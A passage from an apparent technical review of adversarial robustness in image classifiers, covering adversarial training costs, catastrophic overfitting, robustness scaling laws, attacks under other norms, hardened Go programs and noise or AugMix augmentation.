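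This made little difference on RobustBench. Pang and colleagues' larger network has 89.01% clean accuracy and 63.35% robust accuracy. A network of the same design from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, which also used a million synthetic images, has 88.54% clean and 64.20% robust accuracy. With a smaller design, Pang and colleagues are ahead by 1.3 points in clean accuracy and 0.3 points in robust accuracy.

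The CIFAR-10 results fit the limited-data explanation best. As training data grew, the shortfall in clean accuracy relative to the ordinary network shrank from 7.6 points for Mądry and colleagues' entry to 1.1 for the current leader, while robustness also rose. A conflict like the one in the artificial task could still appear at higher levels of robustness. The ordinary network is also a fairly weak standard. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, which would make the current loss about six points.

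Adversarial training still lowers accuracy considerably on CIFAR-100. One RobustBench entry combines an adversarially trained network with a second network and reaches 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is eight points higher than that of the most robust entry, while its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. A single adversarially trained network evidently loses more clean accuracy than robustness requires, though the combination has to run two networks for every prediction.

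### Unequal losses across classes

The losses fall mostly on classes that were already hard. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD attacks at the usual budget of 8/255. These are their results for the two hardest classes and the two easiest:

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
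|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images of cats by 23.5 points while giving them little protection. It lowered accuracy on clean images of cars by only 4.3 points and made them far harder to attack. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of pictures in each class, so class imbalance cannot explain the difference.

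Xu and colleagues offer an explanation based on two clusters of points, a compact one that is easy to classify and a spread-out one that is hard to classify. An attacker can push every point towards the opposite cluster, so adversarial training places the boundary as if the two clusters were closer together. That boundary cuts further into the spread-out cluster. In their example, this raises the error on clean inputs for the hard class and lowers it for the easy one.

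Better defences have not removed the imbalance between classes. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, calculated a robustness score for each class in 17 CIFAR-10 models from the ℓ2 leaderboard. Cats had the lowest score in 76% of the models, and the more robust models tended to have wider gaps between classes. Training can make the weak classes more robust, but it usually reduces accuracy or robustness elsewhere. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports that giving weak classes more weight in the loss reduced overall accuracy or robustness. A later method, in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), made cats and deer significantly more robust and some of the stronger classes slightly less so.

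### Counting the computing

The attack inside each training step accounts for most of the extra computing. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the cost in forward passes, where one forward pass means running the network once on a batch of pictures. An ordinary training step costs about three: one to compute the loss and about two to compute the gradients for the weights. A TRADES step with a ten-step attack costs 27:

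- Each of the ten attack steps takes a forward pass and a gradient for the picture, which costs about as much as another forward pass. That makes 20.
- The attack also needs the network's answer on the unaltered picture, which adds one.
- Computing the loss on the altered and unaltered pictures takes two.
- Computing the gradients for the weights takes four, because the loss involves two versions of every picture.

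Adversarial training is therefore about nine times as expensive per step. By the same count, Mądry and colleagues' seven-step attack costs 17 forward passes, or nearly six times the ordinary price. The finished network is no slower at prediction than an ordinary network of the same size. (Pruning can make it smaller, at some risk to its robustness.)

### "Free" and single-step training

Computing gradients for the weights also yields the gradient for the picture with almost no extra work. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) uses both. It trains on each batch m times in a row, and each time it updates the weights and moves the altered pictures one step further. The next batch starts with the changes left over from the last one. The method divides the number of passes through the dataset by m to keep the total computation near that of ordinary training.

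Increasing the number of repeats from two to eight lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.45% to 85.96% but raised accuracy under PGD from about 34% to about 47%. Ten repeats were worse than eight on both measures. A run took around 13 hours regardless of the number of repeats, so the "free" method was still slow. On RobustBench, the method has 86.11% clean accuracy and 41.47% robust accuracy, and the robust figure is about 2.6 points lower than that of Mądry and colleagues' entry.

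*Fast is better than free* (2020) returns to the one-step FGSM attack but starts it from a random point within the perturbation budget. By Bartoldson and colleagues' counting method, a training step with a one-step attack takes about as much compute as five forward passes, or 1.7 times as much as an ordinary step. The paper's RobustBench entry has 83.34% clean accuracy and 43.21% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy is within a percentage point of Mądry and colleagues' result, with a much smaller network.

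### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network's accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero partway through training, while the network still resists the one-step attack it trains on. Robust overfitting, by contrast, is a gradual decline. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a final robust accuracy of 0.00% for plain FGSM training without early stopping, compared with 50.48% for training with ten-step PGD.

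Once the network's loss curves sharply within the budget, FGSM's single step produces only harmless changes, and the network stops learning about the dangerous ones. The random start helps because it makes the total change shorter on average, and the loss is closer to a straight line over a shorter distance. But in experiments in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start only delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70, and it also fails at larger budgets.

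A collapsed network can regain its robustness if training switches briefly to PGD. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a test that dropped the random start but made this switch for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network kept recovering, while one trained with the usual single-step method collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches.

Other methods aim to prevent the collapse. According to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), GradAlign keeps the loss gradients at the unaltered and altered pictures similar, so that the loss stays closer to linear. N-FGSM adds stronger noise before the step and lets the result exceed the budget, which prevents catastrophic overfitting, according to *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026).

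Researchers are still studying the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor whose trigger is the change the one-step attack makes. The record-holding CIFAR-10 networks avoid the problem by using ten-step attacks, which take more computing.

### How far scaling could go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether enough computing would make CIFAR-10 classifiers fully robust. They trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They used seven generator settings to vary image quality, which they measured by FID. This score compares the statistics of generated and real images, and is zero for a perfect match. Scores for the seven settings ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

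From more than 200 training runs they derived a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and training data. With N for the number of weights and D for the number of training pictures, one version is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}.$$

L is the TRADES loss on test pictures under a 40-step PGD attack. The first term shrinks as the network grows, but halving it takes a network about 18 times as large. The second shrinks as the amount of training data grows, and halving it takes about 20 times as many pictures. The third term is the minimum loss that remains however large the network and the data become, though better pictures can lower it.

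A straight line fitted to the results converts loss into accuracy under attack:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L.$$

With perfect synthetic images and unlimited model size and data, the loss would fall to 0.48 and accuracy would plateau at about 90%. With the best generator in the study, the loss has a floor of 0.56, which puts the plateau at about 84%.

The formula was useful at ordinary scales. According to the formula, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too little data for their amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third as large on more pictures, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. They set their record with a larger run of more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

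They put human performance on attacked pictures at about 90% and estimate that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ operations to match it, even with unlimited perfect data. That many operations would take 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024 about 3,000 years, and is hundreds of millions of times the number used to set the record. They conclude that progress needs better training methods and network designs, since scaling alone is impractical.

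These predictions extrapolate far beyond the data and are sensitive to small changes in the formula. A second formula fitted to the same experiments has a floor of 0.52, which corresponds to a plateau of about 87% under the same conversion. The experiments also used only one type of network, one training method and one dataset. No entry on RobustBench comes close to either plateau, so the predictions can't be tested against the leaderboard yet.

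### Attacked pictures that fool people too

A plateau below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or from attacked pictures that are impossible to classify correctly. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI, classified the attacked versions. The three people then classified the originals.

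On average, the people gave about 64% of the attacked pictures their original label, and each person did at least 21% worse than on the unattacked versions. If they classified every other attacked picture in the test set correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four classifiers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. Some of these showed nothing recognisable. In 39% of them, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

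The study was small, and its participants were hardly independent. The attacks also targeted the network rather than the people, so 90.46% does not measure how well people would withstand attacks aimed at them. The close match with the predicted plateau may be partly luck.

Even so, the invalid pictures complicate the argument that robustness and accuracy need not conflict. Yang and colleagues measured distances only between pictures already in the datasets, where different classes are far apart. An attacker can create new pictures that lie between them, and at a budget of 8/255 some of these apparently cross from one class into another. A classifier that keeps the original label for such a picture is robust by the benchmark's definition, but its label doesn't match the class people see.

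## Which attacks get past an adversarially trained model?

The robust accuracies in the last two sections all assume an attacker who keeps to the norm and budget used in training, but real attackers have no reason to do so. They can make larger changes, distribute them differently, rotate the image or cover part of it, and adversarial training protects much less well against all of these. It can also fail within the intended budget if the attack used in training was too weak or never adapted to the network.

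### Larger budgets and other norms

As the budget grows past its training value, robust accuracy falls faster for some networks than for others, so a network that leads at one budget can trail at another. On ImageNet, Scionis and colleagues found that changing the ℓ∞ budget moved each of the ten models they compared by at least two places in the ranking.

Changing the norm does more damage. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes to a picture, so an ℓ1 budget allows a few very large changes. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) used an ℓ1 budget of 2,000 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, enough to push about eight colour values from one end of the range to the other. Their ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows at most four levels on any one colour value but up to 12,288 levels in total, so each budget allows changes that the other forbids.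 A network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks kept 71.0% accuracy under those attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose an ℓ∞ or an ℓ1 attack for each picture.

Rotations are even more damaging. People can still easily recognise a picture that has been rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to three pixels, but these changes alter many pixels by far more than four levels. The same network's accuracy was 8.7% when the attacker could choose between this transformation and an ℓ∞ attack.

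### Training against several attacks at once

The obvious remedy is to train against every kind of attack the defender can think of. Tramèr and Boneh ran each attack on each training picture, then trained either on all the results or only on the one with the highest loss. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker picks the more effective of two attacks for each picture.

| Training | ℓ∞ or ℓ1 attack | ℓ∞ attack or rotation |
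|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Against the other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Against both, using every attacked picture | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Against both, using only the worst | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible if one network could match both specialists | 66.2% | 71.0% |

Training against both attacks works far better than training against one, but falls about five points short of the ideal. These networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, so the shortfall comes from new pictures, as in the data-shortage explanation of the loss in clean accuracy. The computation needed grows in proportion to the number of attack types. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) instead merges the norms into a single PGD attack, which can be stronger than the separate attacks it replaces.

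An attacker can also mix attacks, for example by using half the rotation budget and half the ℓ∞ budget on the same picture. This lowered the best network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes helped the attacker less, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. The linear score from the first section explains why. If one attack can shift the score by at most 4 and another by at most 6, half of each shifts it by at most 5, less than the stronger attack alone. This argument does not cover rotation, which moves pixels instead of adding to them.

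Tramèr and Boneh also proved that for some tasks no network can resist both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. They used the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, where one input matches the label 95% of the time and thousands of others are each weakly correlated with it. If 10,000 weak inputs average 0.03 in the direction of the label, they sum to about 300. An ℓ1 budget of 2 can flip the reliable input from +1 to −1 but can move the sum by only 2. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can move the sum by 600 but barely changes the reliable input. The ℓ1 attack therefore defeats a classifier that relies on the one input, and the ℓ∞ attack defeats one that relies on the sum. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Real pictures are evidently easier to defend, since training against both attacks got within about five points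 of the ideal.

Recent work has improved results only slightly. Researchers now usually report union accuracy, the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly under all three of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a system that routes each picture among several specialised networks. Its union accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 18.23%, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods. Its union accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, is 39.65%, compared with 37.52% and 35.84%.

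Such figures are hard to compare across papers because the budgets vary. *S2O* (2026) reports the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 in two settings, with ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255 and 8/255. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, tested leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench against several norms and reports a drop of 23.5 points in the worst case. The paper is inconsistent about what that figure compares, so the figure is only a rough guide.

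### Distortions nobody trained for

A defender cannot list every possible attack in advance. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, therefore tested networks on attacks that played no part in their training. They used the ℓ1 attack and five others:

- Elastic warps the picture smoothly, as if someone had printed it on rubber.
- JPEG alters the frequency components that the JPEG format stores, instead of the pixels.
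- Fog and Snow add simulated weather.
- Gabor overlays a striped texture.

Each attack uses gradients to steer its distortion towards causing a mistake. The fog attack, for instance, adjusts the shape of the fog. Random versions of the four new attacks (all but Elastic and ℓ1) hardly affected the networks.

Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100 and scored them against each attack. They added up a network's accuracy at six sizes of distortion, then divided by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training against that attack achieved at each size. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as one trained against that attack. The last column averages the scores for the six unforeseen attacks. Budgets are in brightness levels.

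| Training attack and budget | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞, 8, and ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Adversarial training gives some protection against unfamiliar attacks. Training with a modest ℓ∞ budget tripled the unforeseen score, and ℓ2 training raised it further, helping against every attack except fog. But the score reached only about half of what training for each attack would achieve. Raising the ℓ∞ budget from 8 to 32 improved the ℓ∞ score but lowered the unforeseen one by ten points, so testing only with ℓ∞ attacks would make the network look safer. Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together doubled the computation and added 0.1 points.

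The size of the distortion also matters. A network trained against ℓ2 attacks seemed to resist mild elastic warping, but tests with stronger warping showed that little of its robustness had carried over.

Small ℓ∞ budgets, which let each pixel change by only a few brightness levels, also don't cover patch attacks. In these, the attacker changes a small area by any amount, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign or wearing printed spectacle frames to fool a face-recognition system.

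### Training on weak or precomputed attacks

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the images that the training attack produces. That loss can fall because the network has become robust, or because the attack no longer finds changes that fool the network. Single-step training is prone to the second outcome, which is called catastrophic overfitting when it happens suddenly.

Ensemble adversarial training tries to prevent this by generating some of the attacked pictures on other networks, which stay fixed throughout, so changes in the new network's gradients cannot weaken those attacks. But those attacks also don't search for the new network's own weak points. Mądry and colleagues found that attacks generated on another network are usually milder, so training on them leaves out the worst changes a white-box attacker could make.

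Even PGD can be a weak attack. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on MNIST digits against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together, and it appeared to resist all three. Its first layer had learned to ignore any pixel darker than a threshold of about 0.3, the ℓ∞ budget. Most pixels in MNIST are black, so an ℓ∞ attacker cannot raise them above the threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can, by brightening a few pixels a lot, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD does not find these changes. Attacks that do not use gradients found them and cut accuracy to 52%.

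### Two cases from network intrusion detection

An intrusion detector classifies records of network traffic as normal or malicious, and an attacker alters malicious traffic to make it look normal. Alatawi (*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, 2026) ran eight attacks on one neural network and used the roughly 820,000 altered records to retrain fifteen kinds of detector. On new records from the same eight attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 56% to 25% (the abstract gives 41% as the starting point).

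After retraining, success rates for individual attacks varied widely around the average. FGSM succeeded 3% of the time and PGD 5%, but ZOO still succeeded 44% of the time and CW∞ 39%. Against an ensemble of detectors with no adversarial training, CW∞ succeeded only 9% of the time. The most robust system combined an ensemble with adversarial training and let through 3% of altered records on average, but 27% of those from ZOO.

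Even that 3% is weak evidence of how the detectors would perform against an attacker who adapts. Alatawi made every altered record by attacking the original network, not the hardened detectors. The eight attacks also leave recognisable marks, since a separate classifier was 97% accurate at identifying which one had produced a given record. The hardened detectors may have learned to spot those marks, and a new attack might not leave them.

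A detector may also meet a new kind of malicious traffic. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) tested four detectors without adversarial training on both altered versions of known attacks and new kinds of attack. With false alarms on 1% of normal traffic, the detectors caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of known attacks under the strongest realistic alterations. Zaro then retrained them without one family of attacks, such as botnets or password guessing, and tested them on that family. Average detection fell to 76.2% for the best detector and 22.8% for the worst. Because of this result, Zaro dropped a plan to use altered attacks as a stand-in for new ones.

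### New adversaries against hardened Go programs

In the board game Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The best programs play far better than any person, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that beats KataGo, the strongest open-source program, even though amateurs can beat the adversary. The adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the ring. KataGo's developer then added such positions to the program's training games. The original adversary stopped winning, but after further training against the retrained program, it won 47% of games.

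Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more adversarial training would remove the vulnerability. They chose Go because it should favour the defender. Go programs are extremely strong on average, an attacker can only make legal moves, and playing well against an adversary does not conflict with playing well in general. The attackers could query the program's neural network but could not see its weights or compute gradients through it.

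They first trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo. They then hardened an earlier version over nine rounds. In each round, they trained the program against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved program. By the end, the program lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against, but new adversaries did much better. In the table, "visits" measures how much the program searches before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play.

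| Hardened program | New adversary's strategy | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Getting the program to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Capturing a ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Capturing a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Capturing a long ring | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Capturing a ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |

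The adversaries took much less computing to train than the programs they attacked. The one that won 91% of its games took 6% as much, the one that won 81% took less than 5%, and the one that won 42% took 26%.

Most of the new adversaries used variations on the ring. A person sees little difference between these variations and can defend against all of them about equally easily, but the program had to learn each one separately. Changing the network design did not help either. Tseng and colleagues trained a program based on a vision transformer, without adversarial training, and an adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

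Hardening did make the program more difficult to attack. The adversary that won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions won only 4% when the program searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed adversary took little computing, and suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover all possible ones. Producing the attacks is the bottleneck. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the program. Go differs from the image tests in one important way, though, since no budget requires the adversary's moves to resemble normal play.

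### A geometric explanation

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that there is always another attack because a network assigns far too much of the space of possible pictures to each class. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. If the cat manifold runs through nearly the whole space, every picture of a truck is close to some part of it, and a small change is enough to make the network classify the truck as a cat.

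To explore a region, they start from a picture of random noise and follow the gradient until the network is 90% sure of the class. They repeat this many times and measure how widely the resulting pictures spread, using the participation ratio

$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where λⱼ is the variance of the pictures along the j-th of a set of perpendicular directions. If they vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 20.

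The ratio is about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, out of a possible 3,072. It is about 10 for real photographs of one class, and another measure of dimension gives about 20. Samples from the network's regions look like noise to a person. The same happens with CLIP, which matches pictures to descriptions. Its region for "a photo of a bedroom" has over 135,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, and its region for a string of random letters is just as large.

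In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues used ordinary PGD on public CLIP models to make images that also fooled six commercial AI models, with success rates from 22% to 100%.

The link between dimension and vulnerability rests partly on a derivation and partly on measurements. The derivation concerns a toy model, in which the region is a flat ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space with D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

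$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\Big\}^2,$$

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term covers the directions in which it does extend, where only the part of the distance beyond its edge counts. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a region with few dimensions to about 50 for one that has them all.

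In this model, more dimensions shorten the distances, but the distances remain too long to explain adversarial examples. An attacker who changes every number in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it a squared distance of only about 3. Real regions also differ from the model's flat ellipsoids because they have some thickness in all 3,072 dimensions. A network's output changes continuously, so a confidently classified picture usually stays in its class after a tiny change in any direction.

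Salvatore and colleagues measured 18 real networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks had regions with fewer dimensions, and random noise lay further from those regions. The squared distance was close to zero for the regions with the most dimensions and about 600 for those with the fewest. Distances from real photographs followed the same pattern. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, about 25 times that of real photographs. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the three classes with the smallest regions had ratios of 80 to 140, and their samples were recognisable as a deer, a dog and a horse.

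These results are correlations, so adversarial training may make networks robust by shrinking the regions, or it may have the two effects separately. The measurement method could also produce part of the pattern. Random noise spreads over all 3,072 dimensions, so if a small change to the input is enough to make a network confident, the samples stay near their starting points and the ratio is high. The ratio and the distance would then partly measure the same thing. The 0.9 threshold is also much stricter for robust networks than for ordinary ones. On pictures they classify correctly, robust networks typically give the right class only 60% to 70% probability, while ordinary networks often give it over 95%.

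Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become fully robust until their regions are as small as those of human concepts. Nobody had trained any of the 18 networks to have smaller regions, so a more direct test would be to do that and see whether robust accuracy rises.

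## What does training on noisy or altered inputs achieve?

Generating random noise takes almost no computation, so noise augmentation needs far less computation than adversarial training and takes hardly longer than ordinary training. It makes networks much better at classifying noisy images and somewhat better at classifying blurred ones, but only slightly more resistant to attacks.

### How noise augmentation works

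Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, took a network already trained on ImageNet and continued its training as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and leave half of them unaltered.
2. In the other half, add a separate random amount to every number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
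3. Move any result below 0 or above 1 back to that limit.
4. Compute the loss with the original labels and adjust the weights to lower it.

Each picture gets new noise every time it comes up.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what small noise does to a network. Suppose the network has one output f(x), and training minimises the squared error ½(f(x) − t)², where t is the correct output. Adding a small amount ξᵢ to each input changes the output by roughly the sum of ξᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ, where ∂f/∂xᵢ is the output's sensitivity to input i. The change is as likely to be up as down, so it averages to zero, but its square does not. Averaged over the noise, the training goal becomes

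$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-t)^2\big]\;+\;\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\Big].$$

The second term penalises sensitivity, and more noise increases the penalty. The full calculation also produces a term that multiplies the error f(x) − t by a factor that depends on how sharply f curves. Bishop showed that, to the same accuracy, this term vanishes at the weights that minimise the whole expression, because the errors there average out to almost zero. Cross-entropy loss leads to a similar penalty.

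### Random noise compared with the worst change

For a linear score w·x, the sensitivities are the weights. Training with noise therefore penalises the sum of their squares, while the most an ℓ∞ attack can move the score is proportional to the sum of their absolute values. With only two inputs, noise and attack have similar effects. In the earlier example with weights (2, −1), the worst change of 0.1 per input moved the score by 0.3, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically moves it by 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22.

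With many inputs, random noise moves the score far less than the worst change of the same size. In the first section's example of 3,072 equal weights, noise of 8/255 per number typically moved the score by 0.03, while the worst change moved it by 1.74. Both changes take the picture equally far from the original, an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. The worst change is in the direction of the weights, but the noise is in a random direction, which in 3,072 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the weights. For noise to typically move the score by 1.74, it would need a standard deviation of 1.74 per number, which is more than the whole brightness range.

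The ratio of 55 is the square root of 3,072. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same square-root rule for linear classifiers with random weights, and *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the theory to nonlinear ones. Rusak and colleagues' measurements on an ordinary ImageNet network roughly agree. Random noise had to reach a length of 39.0 to fool the network on half of the test pictures, but an attack of length 0.12 cut its accuracy to 41.1%. The noise was more than 300 times as long as the attack, compared with the 388 given by the square root of the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture.

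### Gains on ordinary corruptions

Noise augmentation does better against corruptions that aren't designed to fool the network. ImageNet-C, the standard test described in the first section, and its CIFAR-10 counterpart, CIFAR-10-C, both use 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Researchers often report ImageNet-C results as mean corruption error (mCE). For each type of corruption, they divide the network's total error over the five levels by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and average the 15 ratios. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

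Rusak and colleagues found that the benefit depends heavily on the amount of noise. The best σ for their network was about 0.5, which is half the brightness range and far outside the small-noise limit of Bishop's analysis. At that level, the error rate on ImageNet-C fell from 60.8% to 50.6%. Three of the 15 corruptions are kinds of noise, which inflates the overall improvement, but error on the other 12 still fell from 57.7% to 52.9%. Mixing several lower noise levels helped less on those 12, leaving an error of 54.8%.

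They also trained a small second network to generate the noise that fooled the classifier most, with each pixel's noise independent of its neighbours'. Training the classifier on this noise lowered the error on all 15 corruptions a little further, to 48.9%.

### AugMix

Gaussian noise is only one way to alter a picture. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, combined several others:

1. Make three altered copies of a picture by applying one to three random operations to each, such as rotating it, shifting it or reducing the number of colour levels.
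2. Average the three copies with random weights.
3. Blend the average with the original picture in a random proportion.
4. Repeat the process to get a second altered picture.
5. Train on the original picture, with an extra loss term that penalises disagreement between the network's predictions for the original and the two altered versions.

Blending keeps the picture recognisable, whereas a long chain of operations can ruin it. Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that overlap with the test corruptions, including noise, blur and changes in contrast or brightness.

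AugMix reduced the average error rate of four network designs from 29.0% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 55.6% to 38.3% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, it lowered mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4 and improved results on all 15 corruption types. Altering the training images does not always help, as Cutout and CutMix left the CIFAR-10-C error about a percentage point higher than ordinary training did.

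One network's CIFAR-10-C error was 26.9% after ordinary training and 17.0% after training with random operations alone. Adding the disagreement penalty to the random operations lowered the error to 14.7%, adding the mixing instead lowered it to 13.1%, and adding both lowered it to 11.2%.

The next table compares AugMix with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 on the same network design, using accuracies that Rusak and colleagues measured on ImageNet-C.

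| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| All 15 corruptions | 39.2% | 49.4% | 48.3% |
| The 12 that are not noise | 42.3% | 47.1% | 50.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 58% | 41% |
| Glass blur | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Motion blur | 39% | 43% | 54% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% | 60% |
| Snow | 33% | 35% | 40% |
| Brightness | 68% | 68% | 69% |
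| Contrast | 39% | 39% | 51% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% | 47% |

AugMix is the better general remedy, because most of noise training's lead comes from corruptions that closely resemble its training data. Rusak and colleagues point out that AugMix may have a smaller advantage of the same kind, since reducing the number of colour levels, as AugMix does, makes a picture look much like a heavily compressed JPEG.

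Neither method lowers clean accuracy much. AugMix raised it, and noise training lowered it by 0.2 points when half of each batch was left unaltered. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added noise to every training picture and lost more accuracy. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.9% to 74.2% with a σ of 0.4, and to 72.4% with a σ of 0.8.

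### Why fog and contrast get worse

On CIFAR-10, training on noise can sharply reduce accuracy on some kinds of corruption even when it raises the average. Ford and colleagues trained a network with noise levels chosen at random up to σ = 0.1, which raised its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 76.3% to 81.2%. Accuracy rose from 59.3% to 91.8% on shot noise (the grain of a photograph taken in poor light) and from 51.1% to 79.6% on glass blur. But it fell from 81.2% to 71.6% on motion blur, from 90.4% to 71.5% on fog and from 92.2% to 58.9% on reduced contrast. At the most severe contrast reduction, it fell from 85.7% to 19.4%. Training with noise up to σ = 0.4 made the average worse than training without noise.

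Noise training appears to do less damage in the ImageNet table, possibly in part because the published ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, and compression also lowers the accuracy of ordinary networks. When Ford and colleagues applied the heaviest fog directly, noise training lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 39.6%. On the compressed files, it lowered accuracy only from 42.9% to 40.3%.

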